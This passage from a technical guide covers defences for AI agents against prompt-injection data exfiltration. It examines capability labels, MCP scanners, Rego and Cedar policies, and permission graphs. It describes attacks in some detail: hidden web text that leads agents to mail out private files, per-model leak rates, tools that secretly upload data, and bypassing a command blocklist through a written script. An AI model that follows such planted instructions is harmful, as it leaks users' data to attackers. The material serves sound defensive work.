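| Gmail message | Log of recent tool calls | New issue | 3 |
| Web page | Slack history | Email campaign | 4 |
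| Web page | Database | Linear issue | 1 |
| Web page | Work plan on monday.com | Name of a music collection folder | 0 |
| Web page | Linear projects | monday.com item | 2 |
| Microsoft 365 mail | Older mail | Microsoft 365 mail | 3 |

Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 tries succeeded. The chain that never leaked data would have required the model to put a work plan into the name of a music folder. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to how unrelated the three tools were. But all ten chains have the same labels, so a combination rule gives them all the same result. The labels show that a leak is possible, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is.

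Turning off approvals made the attacks easier, but it is a realistic setting. Zhao and colleagues cite usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users approve all actions automatically.

The choice of model made an even larger difference. Another test used only the chain from web page to local file to Gmail, with seven models, five host applications and three styles of malicious instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-4.1 leaked it 12 times, nine of them in the host application Codex, so the host matters too.

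Even with 75 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The attackers also did not adapt their text to the models that resisted, and the models date from 2025. Still, the same configuration can be much safer with one model than with another. A scanner that reads only the tool list will report the same combination for both. An organisation that accepts a finding because its current model is resistant should therefore review that decision when it changes the model.

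### When the description doesn't match the code

If a tool's description is wrong, a model can interpret it perfectly and still choose the wrong label. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, define a tool as inconsistent if at least one of these conditions holds:

claimed functions ≠ actual functions

actual side effects ⊄ declared side effects

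Under the second condition, the tool does something its description doesn't mention. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as converting a local PDF file to text, but its code also uploads the file to an outside service. A scanner that reads the description would give the tool the private-data label but probably not the outbound-channel label. Another tool, supposedly for echoing a message, adds a secret key to its reply. A third places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange without the confirmation step included in its description.

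Developers can cause such errors by accident, for example by changing the code and forgetting to update the description. Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, which uses a model to compare each tool's code with its description. Among 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, they found 1,907 whose descriptions didn't match their code, which is 9.9% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had descriptions. The other 2,170 had no description, which leaves a description-based scanner with little more than a name and a list of inputs.

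*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found substantial mismatches in about 13% of 10,240 servers. Researchers often cite this figure together with Shi and colleagues' 9.9% as "10 to 13%", but the two figures measure different things. The 9.9% is a share of tools, and by Shi and colleagues' definition, 35% of servers have at least one inconsistent tool. Li, Ma and colleagues compared the code of whole servers with repository files such as the README, and they ignored features that a developer had advertised but not built.

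Only some inconsistencies hide a dangerous capability. The most common kind in Shi and colleagues' data, at 35.4% of cases, is a description that claims too much, which could lead a scanner to add an unnecessary label. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.5% of all the tools, and not all of them involve private data or outside communication. Undeclared functions, a separate category, can also cause a scanner to miss a label. For example, Li and colleagues describe a server for a stock-trading service whose documentation omits the functions that place and cancel orders.

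The way a scanner phrases its question to the model can matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 tools that people had checked by hand:

| Question to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Are the description and code consistent? | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Are they inconsistent? | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with a further review if the answers differ | 96.0% | 97.5% |

The model missed more than half of the problems when the question suggested that everything was fine. A question that suggested a problem led the model to find them all, but also to raise more false alarms. Developers who use a model to label tools should test for the same effect, because "Is this tool safe?" and "How could this tool leak data?" may produce different labels.

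The 97.5% figure probably overstates DCIChecker's recall in ordinary use. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the test set, but it flagged only about one in nine in the full collection. Reviewers found five missed problems among the 200 test tools it had passed. If that rate holds for all the tools it passed, it missed nearly 400 more problems, and its recall falls to about 83%. The estimate rests on only five cases, but it shows why a balanced test set can make a checker look better than it is.

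Sometimes a tool's description is accurate but incomplete, and an attacker can use the tool's inputs to make it do more than described. *My Credentials, Please* uses the term "capability laundering" for cases where a tool can read or write files outside the scope that its description and deployment justify. For example, Anthropic's Git server had a tool, `git_add`, that prepares files in a code repository for saving. An attacker could make it add a file from elsewhere on the machine, and another tool would then display the file's contents. A scanner that labels the server as limited to one repository would miss this.

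The same study found file access in 787 of 4,806 servers it had classified under another function. This is only a rough warning sign, since many of these servers have a good reason to store files. In a separate step, the researchers confirmed 150 cases by planting fake credentials outside the permitted area. They checked that an attack returned the credentials without a sandbox, and that a sandbox stopped the attack while still allowing normal use.

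### Reading the code

Code analysis doesn't rely on descriptions, but the scanner first has to find the code each tool runs. Developers register tools in many ways, including markers above functions, configuration files and frameworks. SCAN-MCP, the system presented in *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a model to suggest which function belongs to each tool. It accepts a suggestion only after checking that the function exists in the server's own code and that something connects it to the tool.

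If no suggestion passes, SCAN-MCP marks the tool as unresolved and excludes it from the rest of the analysis. This prevents false findings based on the wrong function. But if the final report doesn't list unresolved tools, a user may think they are harmless.

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and it reported 27,123 possible security flaws. On a sample of 100 servers, people tried to reproduce 150 of the reports in a sandbox and succeeded with 124, or 83%. Of the 150 reports, 20 involved several tools, and 19 of those were correct. For each of the 19, running only the last tool in the chain did not produce the effect.

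One of their examples shows why a scanner should be careful about removing a label. A server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses those containing words such as `rm`, the command for deleting files. An attacker can use the first tool to write a script containing `rm` and the second to run it, because the second tool checks only the command text, not the script's contents. A scanner that removes the command tool's destructive label because of its list of forbidden words would be wrong once both tools are present.

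Code often calls libraries that a scanner doesn't examine. For instance, `git_add` passes its list of files to a library called GitPython, which stages them. SCAN-MCP records such calls but doesn't follow them. For a remote server, the scanner may have no code at all, so it has to rely on the tool's description.

### ACaM's two-tool example

A tool's code can show that it reads a password and contacts a website, but many harmless tools do both to log in. Telling them apart from harmful ones requires judging whether the password is going where it should. *ACaM*, which Santra, Kirat and colleagues presented in November 2026, analyses an agent's Python code before deployment and divides this work between static analysis and a language model.

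One example is an agent with two tools. `get_news` reads an access token for a news service, stores it in a dictionary that both tools share, and uses it to request headlines. `sync_prefs` sends the whole dictionary to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks reasonable alone, but together they send the news token to a server that doesn't need it.

ACaM first builds a flow graph with a node for each tool, for the model and for the code that controls the agent. Each channel that carries data also has a node. In this example, the channels are the environment variable with the token, the shared dictionary and the two web requests. The graph shows that `get_news` writes to the dictionary and `sync_prefs` reads from it. An ordinary graph of function calls would not connect the two tools, since neither calls the other.

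ACaM then gives each channel one of three secrecy labels, which are, from lowest to highest, PUBLIC, INTERNAL and SECRET. The environment variable is SECRET because its name includes "TOKEN", the web requests are PUBLIC, and the dictionary starts as INTERNAL. A model also suggests a label for each channel, and ACaM keeps the higher of the two, so the model can raise a label but never lower it.

The next step is to fill in a form for each component of the agent, with 19 fixed properties such as whether the component reads a secret, writes files, runs generated code or communicates with the outside. These properties are more specific than the three labels of the trifecta. The model may add properties for the particular agent, and here it proposes one for a secret that passes between tools through shared data. Nearly all properties can be YES, NO or UNKNOWN, and they all start as UNKNOWN.

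The static analysis follows data through the code, examining tools that write to a channel before those that read from it. When it finds that `get_news` puts the token in the dictionary, it raises the label on that dictionary entry from INTERNAL to SECRET. It tracks whether data is untrusted separately from how secret it is. Text from a web page is PUBLIC, so if ACaM combined it with a secret on a single scale, the result would be labeled SECRET and the label wouldn't show that some of the data came from an untrusted source.

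ACaM now fills in every property it can determine from the code facts. These show that `get_news` reads a secret, so the model can't change that property. The model fills in only the remaining properties, such as whether sending the token to the news service is a leak. It answers NO because the service needs the token. For `sync_prefs`, the answer depends on the other tool, so the model records a condition instead of a definite answer.

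Finally, ACaM propagates the known answers through the graph until a complete round changes nothing. This state is called a fixed point. The process must end because an answer can change from open to settled but never back. In the example one round settles everything:

| Property | Before propagation | After propagation |
|---|---|---|
| `get_news` reads a secret | Yes | Yes |
| `get_news` may leak a secret itself | No | No |
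| `sync_prefs` reads a secret | Only if `get_news` stores one in the dictionary | Yes |
| `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | Only if `get_news` stores one in the dictionary | Yes |
| `get_news` takes part in a relay | Only if `sync_prefs` may leak a secret | Yes |

A search of the finished graph then returns the full path from the environment variable through `get_news`, the shared dictionary, and `sync_prefs` to the preferences server. The search does not use a model.

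### How accurate ACaM is

Santra and colleagues labelled 24 agents by hand to test the 19 properties. Ten were real agents, and the other 14 were variants of these with hidden leaks added. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated the score for each possible property value and averaged the results. ACaM scored 0.983. Without a model, it scored 0.934, so the static analysis accounts for most of the score. Models that received the source code without the static analysis scored 0.814, even when the researchers used the best of 12 model and prompt combinations for each agent. Adding the model to the static analysis helped most on agents with hidden leaks, where the score rose from 0.923 to 0.993.

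The researchers also tested how well each method could reconstruct the 14 agents' hidden leaks. They divided each leak into seven facts, including which secret is involved, which tool starts the leak, the order of the calls and how the secret gets out. Each correct fact earned one point and each partly correct fact earned half a point. The score was the total divided by seven.

| Method | Mean score |
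|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, best of three prompts | 0.903 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone, best of three prompts | 0.888 |
| Pysa | 0.342 |
| Semgrep | 0.265 |
| Pysa with a stand-in for the language model | 0.225 |

Pysa is Meta's tool for tracing data through Python code, and Semgrep searches code for patterns. Neither was designed for programs in which a model chooses the next function. Giving Pysa a simple stand-in that passes all data through the model made its results worse. The models working alone usually identified the secret and how it could leave the system, but they got the order of calls wrong or incomplete in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM.

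These are strong results on a small test. The 14 variants come from the same ten agents, and the research team both added the leaks and wrote the correct answers. The team also ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents, and it reported about 1,900 vulnerable paths. People checked the 123 most serious paths and confirmed that all of them exist in the code, and the team built working attacks for ten findings. For the rest, the main check was another language model. Almost 1,700 of the paths are possible prompt injections. That is about 39 per agent, which is a lot for a developer to review.

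ACaM costs about $0.77 and takes about a minute per agent, so price is unlikely to prevent its use. Its scope is more restrictive, since it reads only Python source code and can't analyse remote services or compiled components. It also assumes that the model may call any tool in any order and doesn't account for code that cleans data, both of which can produce false positives. If a program builds a file's path while running, ACaM can't determine which file it will open and treats the contents as INTERNAL, so it can miss secrets. Treating every such file as SECRET would have produced too many false positives.

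When ACaM can't resolve a piece of code, it marks the answer UNKNOWN instead of treating the code as safe. A scanner that applies combination rules can do the same. An agent that definitely lacks one label in a forbidden combination still passes, even if other labels are unknown. If the unknown labels could complete the combination, the result is UNKNOWN. Suppose the office assistant's mail server were remote, with no usable description. The scanner could establish that the agent has untrusted input and private data, but not whether the mail server is an outbound channel. It should report that question so that an engineer can look up what the server does or block its access to outside recipients.

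## Writing the check as a linter rule or a policy

Once each tool has its labels, comparing them with a forbidden set takes only a few lines of code. Collecting the tools from scattered files takes more work, and so does deciding what should happen to an agent that fails. A complete check has six steps:

1. Find the configuration files in the places where each application keeps them.
2. Convert them into one inventory, a list of agents and tools in a single format.
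3. Attach capability labels to every tool.
4. Compare the inventory with the rules.
5. Report each finding, with the file and setting that caused it.
6. Block the deployment, or let it continue with a warning.

A linter does all of this in one program, usually on a developer's machine or in a build pipeline (the automatic checks that a change must pass before release). Policy-as-code moves the fourth step out of the scanner. A general-purpose program evaluates rules written in a formal language and kept in separate files, so a security team can change a rule without changing the scanner.

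### Building the inventory

A scanner can check only the agents it finds. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the documentation of a commercial scanner, lists 14 agent applications. The scanner cannot yet find any servers or skills for OpenCode, and it finds only skills for Amp and OpenClaw.

Real configuration files often contain only a server's launch command, so the scanner also has to obtain the list of tools. Agent Scan does this by running the launch command of each local server, so a malicious configuration could attack the machine that scans it. Snyk's documentation for Agent Scan recommends scanning third-party configurations in a sandbox. By default, Agent Scan prompts the user before it starts each server. Nobody can respond to the prompt in a build pipeline, so the engineer has to add `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` there.

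Snyk's commercial scanner looks up local servers in a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed, without starting them. If a server isn't in the catalogue, or a remote server needs credentials that the scanner lacks, the scanner marks it "Discovery only" and doesn't assess its risk. A pipeline that counts only reported issues would let such a server through, so the inventory should record the server's labels as unknown.

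### The trifecta rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates rules against structured data such as JSON. Its rule language is called Rego. For the office assistant, the labelled inventory could look like this:

```json
{
  "agent": "office-assistant",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "web_fetch", "labels": ["untrusted_input", "outbound_channel"]},
    {"name": "read_file", "labels": ["private_data"]},
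    {"name": "send_mail", "labels": ["outbound_channel"]}
  ]
}
```

`web_fetch` counts as an outbound channel too because it can contact any host. The rule is:

```rego
package main

forbidden := {"untrusted_input", "private_data", "outbound_channel"}

held := {label | some tool in input.tools; some label in tool.labels}

deny_trifecta contains msg if {
    every label in forbidden { label in held }
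    msg := $"{input.agent} has all three trifecta labels"
}
```

Here `input` is the inventory, and `held` is the union of all the tools' labels. The line with `every` is true only if each forbidden label is in that union, which is the condition F ⊆ labels(agent). In that case the rule adds a message to the set `deny_trifecta`. Open Policy Agent outputs sets as JSON arrays, so the result is:

```json
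["office-assistant has all three trifecta labels"]
```

If the engineer removes `send_mail` and restricts the web server to fixed pages on the suppliers' sites, no outbound channel remains and the array is empty.

A rule like this can fail silently when data is missing. Rego treats a missing value as undefined, and most expressions that use an undefined value produce no result. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* gives the example of a rule that builds its message with `sprintf`. When the input lacks the user's name, the rule outputs nothing, even though the user has broken it. If the rule above used `sprintf`, a missing `agent` field would hide the office assistant's violation in the same way. The rule uses the `$"..."` form instead, which prints `<undefined>` in place of the name and still reports the violation.

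A tool without a `labels` field adds nothing to `held`, so the trifecta rule treats it as harmless. Another rule can catch this:

```rego
deny_unlabelled contains msg if {
    some tool in input.tools
    not tool.labels
    msg := $"{tool.name} has no labels"
}
```

An empty list passes, since it means that someone examined the tool and found no dangerous capability.

Another easy mistake is to write `some` where the rule needs `every`. The rule would then flag any agent with at least one of the three labels, which is nearly all of them. Rego's `with` keyword helps find such mistakes because it replaces the input for a single evaluation, so an engineer can test the rule on one invented agent that should pass and another that should fail.

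### An exception that expires

Dana's company may decide to run the assistant as it is for a few months, until it has a mail server that can restrict recipients. Conftest, a command-line program that checks configuration files with Rego, allows for such cases. As Conftest's *Exceptions* explains, a rule named `exception` lists the deny rules that do not apply to a particular input. The one below reads the accepted risks from a separate data file:

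```rego
exception contains rules if {
    some e in data.exceptions
    e.agent == input.agent
    e.owner != ""
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
    rules := ["trifecta"]
}
```

The data file has an entry for the assistant:

```json
{"exceptions": [
  {"agent": "office-assistant", "owner": "Dana",
   "expires": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z"}
]}
```

According to Open Policy Agent's *Time*, `time.now_ns` returns the current time in nanoseconds, and `time.parse_rfc3339_ns` converts a written date into the same unit. An entry without an owner or an expiry date grants no exception, because the missing value is undefined. The list `["trifecta"]` exempts the assistant only from `deny_trifecta`, so it must still pass `deny_unlabelled`.

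Conftest counts exceptions separately in its summary, which keeps the accepted risk visible. By contrast, mcp-scan shows a whitelisted tool in green even if it detects a problem, according to Invariant Labs.

The exception ends on 1 March, but nobody will notice until the check runs again. If it runs only when someone changes the configuration, an unchanged agent could keep its exception for years, so the check should also run on a schedule. Someone other than the agent's owner should approve changes to the data file, because otherwise the owner could extend the date.

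### Admission control

A developer can skip a linter on their own machine, and sometimes in the build pipeline too. Admission control prevents this by making the platform refuse any deployment that fails a policy. Open Policy Agent's *Overview & Architecture* describes how an administrator can configure Kubernetes to query Open Policy Agent whenever someone creates, updates or deletes an object. Kubernetes sends the whole object, Open Policy Agent evaluates its rules, and a deny message stops the change. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Primer via Examples* introduces policies with a common rule that rejects any software image from outside the company's own registry.

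The trifecta rule is harder to apply at this point because a Kubernetes object contains images and environment variables but no capability labels. One solution is to have the build pipeline store the labelled inventory with the deployment. The admission policy can then evaluate the inventory and reject any agent that lacks one.

Kubernetes makes this check only when the object changes. If a remote MCP server later adds a tool, the object stays the same, so Kubernetes doesn't repeat the check. An agent on an employee's laptop never goes through Kubernetes.

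Prisma Cloud's *Admission control* describes an admission-control product built on Open Policy Agent in which each rule can either alert or block. Kyverno, another policy engine for Kubernetes, handles exceptions much as Conftest does. The sample report in Kyverno's *Policy Exceptions* shows the exempted rule with the result "skip" and the exception's name. For skills, a company can run the check earlier. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a scanner that examines a skill package when someone uploads it and applies the company's existing package policies to the result.

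### What Cedar can prove

Tests show only how a rule behaves on the inputs that an engineer thought of. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, is restricted enough that a program can prove some properties for every possible request. A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules about a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context, which holds details such as a message's recipient. A rule for the office assistant could be:

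```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office-assistant",
  action == Action::"send_mail",
  resource
) when { context.recipient == "dana@example.com" };
```

Cedar permits a request if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, write sem(P) for the set of all requests that a policy P permits. To prove that the assistant can send mail only to Dana, an engineer writes that limit as a second policy, C, and checks for all of the assistant's mail requests that

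sem(P) ⊆ sem(C)

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates both policies into logical formulas. A solver then searches for a request that P permits and C does not. It either returns such a request as a counterexample or proves that none exists. Amazon's Zelkova uses the same approach for cloud permissions.

Suppose a colleague later adds a rule that permits any mail whose subject begins with "Price changes". The rule looks reasonable, and test messages to Dana would still pass, but the solver would output an example of a message with that subject line addressed to a stranger.

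Rego is more flexible, which makes such proofs much harder. A Rego rule can search arbitrary nested data and even fetch a web page during evaluation.

A Cedar proof covers the policy but not the tool behind it. If the mail tool has a CC field that the context omits, Cedar will permit a message to Dana even if it also copies the attacker. The program that builds each request therefore has to include every argument that matters.

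### Why a combination rule needs the inventory

Each Cedar request contains a single action. In the attack on the office assistant, fetching the page, reading the contract and sending the mail are three requests, and there is a good reason to permit each of them. The danger is that one agent may make all three, which Cedar cannot detect from any one request. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, call Cedar "stateless by design" and note that this limits its use where the order of actions matters. A program could record what the agent has read and pass the record to Cedar in the context, so that Cedar denies requests to send mail after the agent has opened a web page. But this works only while the agent is running, so it cannot replace a check before deployment.

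To find the combination before deployment, a checker has to look at everything the agent may do. The Rego rule does this with the inventory's labels. If Cedar controls every tool call, an engineer can also derive the labels from the policy. Let U, D and O be the sets of possible requests by one agent that bring in untrusted text, read private data and send information to outsiders. The agent violates the trifecta rule if

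sem(P) ∩ U ≠ ∅ and sem(P) ∩ D ≠ ∅ and sem(P) ∩ O ≠ ∅

Cedar's symbolic compiler can test each of the three parts, and a short program outside Cedar combines the results. If the policy limits mail to Dana and web requests to fixed pages, no permitted request is in O, and the agent passes. A scanner that labels tools by their descriptions would still classify `send_mail` as an outbound channel, because it doesn't read the policy.

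### AutoCedar

The requirements for these policies usually start as ordinary prose. A language model can translate them into Cedar, but the resulting policy may be valid and still permit actions that nobody approved. Vatsa and colleagues' AutoCedar system therefore settles what the requirements mean before the model writes the policy.

Their main example is a web app on which a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track that is under embargo. AutoCedar turns this into a policy as follows:

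1. A model proposes a vocabulary, such as "track", "band" and "under embargo", and a reviewer approves each item. The reviewer can be a person or another model.
2. The model works out which requests each sentence affects and translates the sentence into a short Cedar condition. The reviewer approves these too.
3. From the approved conditions, a program calculates floors, which are requests that the policy must permit, and ceilings, which limit what it may permit.
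4. The model writes the full policy, and Cedar's tools check it against every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and usually gets a counterexample. It cannot change the floors and ceilings.

For each kind of request q, the final policy must satisfy

L ⊆ sem(P) ∩ q ⊆ U

where L is the set of requests in the floors for q, and U is the set that all its ceilings allow. When the researchers removed the embargo rule by hand, Cedar's compiler returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo.

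Vatsa and colleagues first tested AutoCedar on 221 tasks that came with a vocabulary and a set of floors and ceilings. It produced a passing policy for every task, at an average cost of less than five cents. These tasks test only the fourth step. The researchers also compared kinds of feedback on 100 of the tasks. The model passed 85 with one attempt and only the vocabulary and requirements, 94 with repeated attempts and Cedar's ordinary error messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's directions.

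A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a hidden reference policy. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three of AutoCedar's runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed every check but differed from the reference because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the policy to permit something that the reference denied, which gave people too much access.

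Another test used 316 requests taken from requirements for a course registration system, a conference system and a medical records system. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of these, and its policies decided 268 correctly. With direct generation, the figures were 253 and 109.

The proofs can't correct a misunderstanding in the approved vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary gives each user a role called "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check will detect the error. None of the tests measured how often human reviewers would catch such a mistake.

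### Cedar policies from an agent's instructions

Mondl and colleagues start from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the organisation's policy documents, all of which the agent's developer already has. A program creates the Cedar vocabulary from the tool definitions, and a model writes the rules. Cedar's tools then check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, while a second model judges whether the rules match the original text. The method has no approved floors and ceilings, so it relies on the second model to judge whether a rule has the right meaning.

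Mondl and colleagues tested the method on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written an 88-rule safety policy for the benchmark and programmed 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the whole policy, had a model add some constraints from the earlier team's tool server, and applied the resulting rules to recordings of agents at work.

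The recorded agents broke none of the 23 handwritten rules while those rules were active. The Cedar policies would still have blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 runs with manipulative prompts. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their Cedar rules cover more of the policy than the handwritten ones.

But the results suggest that the rules may be too strict. Across the three versions of the ordinary tasks, 259 runs included an attempt to write to the records, and Cedar would have blocked 253 of them. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing and to obtain confirmation. A live agent might learn to do both after a refusal, but these runs were recorded, so the agents couldn't respond to refusals. The test measured how much of the policy Cedar enforced, not whether the agents could still do their jobs.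 Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections entirely if the policies are too narrow.

### Agent Audit

*Agent Audit*, a March 2026 paper from the University of Southern California, presents a linter that needs no custom policy. It runs four scanners in parallel, for Python code, secrets, MCP configuration and operating-system privileges, and has 57 rules in total. The configuration scanner reads nine formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code, Cursor and Windsurf. Eleven of the rules concern MCP:

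| What the rule examines | Problems it reports |
|---|---|
| One server or tool | Broad file access, unverified source, sensitive environment variables, no sandbox, no authentication, insecure input schema, malicious description, argument injection |
| The list of servers | Too many servers, or a tool that imitates one on another server |
| Changes over time | Differences from an earlier approved state |

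None of these rules combines capability labels. In the office assistant's configuration, the linter might warn about the mail token or the lack of a sandbox, but it has no rule for the trifecta.

Each finding has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which determines its tier:

| Tier | Score |
|---|---|
| Block | 0.92 or more |
| Warn | 0.60 to below 0.92 |
| Info | 0.30 to below 0.60 |
| Suppressed | Below 0.30 |

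The scanner gives a dangerous operation a starting score of 0.90 if it is inside an agent's tool, just below the threshold for blocking, and 0.55 if it is in ordinary code. If the scanner finds that the code cleans or checks the input, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers a finding in a tool to 0.18 and hides it from the user. Python's `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type, counts as such a check, so a tool that confirms its input is text and then runs that text as code could go unreported, even though the check gives no protection.

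The researchers tested Agent Audit on 22 samples with 42 known flaws, some from published vulnerabilities and others from patterns in real agent code. It found 40 of the flaws and reported six false positives, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. It missed a password in a Markdown file and a background process that its developers had not yet finished writing a rule for. Semgrep found 10 flaws and Bandit, a security linter for Python, found 11. They reported no false positives but missed all the MCP flaws.

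All six false positives were safe settings flagged by the rules for MCP configuration. The linter also found all ten MCP configuration flaws in the benchmark, so its precision on configuration is about 10 in 16, or 63%. The paper does not report this figure, which is calculated here from its published counts. Elsewhere the paper counts nine MCP flaws, which would give 60%. With so few findings, the true figure could be from about 40% to 80%, but the rules that read configuration files are clearly the least precise part of the linter. The same researchers measured a precision of 98.5% on synthetic examples, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test cases.

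A scan takes about a second, so it can run on every change. The build pipeline can reject a change when a finding reaches a chosen severity, and it can send the results to GitHub in SARIF, a standard format for scanner findings.

### What other scanners check

Most rules in other scanners also check one component or setting at a time. Invariant Labs' reference for mcp-scan lists 16 codes for security problems, and only the two toxic flows, TF001 and TF002, depend on a combination of capabilities. The others cover problems such as hidden instructions in a tool's description or a password in a skill.

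Cisco AI Defense's *MCP Scanner* looks for malicious tools using text patterns, a language model and Cisco's own online service, and users can run these methods together or separately. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* adds data-flow analysis for skills and a filter for false positives, and organisations can adjust its scan policy.

Trustabl's *Policy index* lists rules for agent code, each with a severity and a confidence. One rule flags agent definitions that turn off permission prompts. Another flags subagents (helpers that the main agent can call) with shell access. A third flags subagents that can write files or fetch web pages. Either capability triggers this rule, whereas a combination rule would require both.

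Snyk Labs' *Toxic Flow Analysis* describes a more ambitious method, in which mcp-scan models the possible sequences of tool calls and scores the dangerous ones. Snyk's commercial scanner, however, scores each server on its own, from 0 to 1,000 in categories that include untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. By default, a score of 600 or more in any category raises an issue. The scanner has no category for outbound channels and doesn't score combinations across servers.

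For the office assistant, this could produce one issue for the web server and another for the file server. The same two issues would appear if the servers belonged to different agents that never shared data. Customers can write their own conditions on the scores, such as "Private data risk is 600 or higher", but Snyk gives no example of a condition that spans several servers. An organisation that wants to enforce the trifecta rule across an agent's whole tool list may therefore have to build the inventory itself and run a rule like the Rego one.

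## From a list of capabilities to a graph of paths

The Rego rule for the office assistant performs a union check, which pools the labels of all the agent's tools. But a leak also requires both the stranger's text and the private data to reach the model that decides to send a message. A path check looks for routes that allow this. It can clear a system that the union check flags if the three labels belong to parts that can't pass text to each other.

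### The permission graph

A permission graph has a node for each tool, each model context (the text that a model works from), and each store that several agents use, such as a memory file. Tools keep their capability labels. An edge x → y means that information can pass from x to y. Published graphs have more detail. The graph in *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also includes prompts, models and approval rules, and it records separately which components can call each other and where data can go. ACaM's flow graph is similar, as are the graphs of accounts and roles that cloud security tools draw.

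For a label ℓ, let R(ℓ) be the set of contexts that information from a tool with that label can reach along the edges. A system violates the trifecta rule if it has a context m such that

m ∈ R(untrusted input) ∩ R(private data), and m can call a tool labelled "outbound channel"

To compute R(ℓ), a program starts at the tools labeled ℓ and follows edges until it finds no new contexts. A path can go from one context to another through a shared tool only if the tool stores what the first context writes and the second can read it.

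Some rule formats exempt paths that include certain steps. A rule in *No Attack Required* (2026) consists of sources, sinks and gates. A chain from a source to a sink is a violation unless a step between them is a gate, such as a confirmation prompt. This relies heavily on confirmation prompts, even though Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command. *FAVA* (2026) has a more compact format, in which `secret -> net:*` forbids data labelled secret from reaching any network destination.

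### When all tools share one context

In the office assistant, a single context connects everything:

```text
web_fetch  <-->  context  <-->  read_file
                    ^
                    |
                    v
                send_mail
```

The host adds each tool's result to the context, and the model can copy anything in the context into the arguments of its next call. Every tool can therefore pass information to every other tool in two steps. If any tool has the untrusted input label, the context is in R(untrusted input), and the same is true of private data. The path check therefore reports a violation exactly when the agent has all three labels, which is the same result as the union check. This is true for any number of tools. With thirty tools, for example, the 60 edges to and from the context connect all 870 ordered pairs.

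When all of an agent's tools share one context, searching for paths adds no information beyond the list of capabilities, but it can produce many redundant findings. For example, if five tools bring in untrusted text, five others read private data and another five send data out, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. A scanner should report them as one finding because they all go through the same context.

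It is often unclear who should remove these edges. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an attack on an agent with two MCP servers, one for fetching web pages and one for converting files to Markdown. Hidden text on a page makes the agent convert a local file and send the result out through the web-fetching server. Each server's developers can fix their own bugs, but neither team can stop web content from triggering a file read. The paper examines five agent protocols, including MCP, and finds that none assigns responsibility for security where protocols meet.

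### Separate contexts

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, among others, objects that the hazard belongs to a context, not to an agent. An agent is an ordinary program that can run several contexts, each with its own tools, and its code controls what passes between them. A union check over the whole agent would flag such a program even if no context ever received both a stranger's text and a secret.

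The objection is right about what to check, and Meta's Rule of Two partly reflects it by applying to one session at a time. But messages between contexts can weaken their separation. Suppose a developer splits the office assistant into a reader, which has `web_fetch`, and a writer, which has `read_file` and `send_mail`. The union check flags every design below because the tools together always have all three labels.

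| Design | Untrusted text reaches | Private data reaches | Path check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context with all three tools | The only context | The only context | Violation |
| The reader sends the writer a summary in free text | Reader and writer | Writer | Violation |
| The reader sends the writer only checked prices | Reader | Writer | No violation |
| Checked prices, but the writer can send the reader questions in free text | Reader | Reader and writer | Violation |
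| Checked prices and free-text questions, but the web server allows only fixed supplier pages | Reader | Reader and writer | No violation |

Splitting the agent achieves little if the reader can send the writer a free-text summary, because the summary may include the hidden passage. With checked prices, a program between the two contexts accepts only a number and a product code from Dana's list. An attacker can still falsify a price but can't send the writer an instruction to mail a contract.

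The writer's questions also open a route from the writer to the reader. If a question mentions a confidential price, a hijacked reader can leak it by requesting a page on the attacker's site with the price in the URL. A network allowlist blocks this route unless attackers can collect data from a site on the list, as in the Antigravity attack.

Shared memory can also reconnect separated contexts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a research agent that searches the web and an operations agent that sends email. The research agent can hand work to the operations agent, and both use the same session database. Removing only the handoff would still leave a route between the agents through the database.

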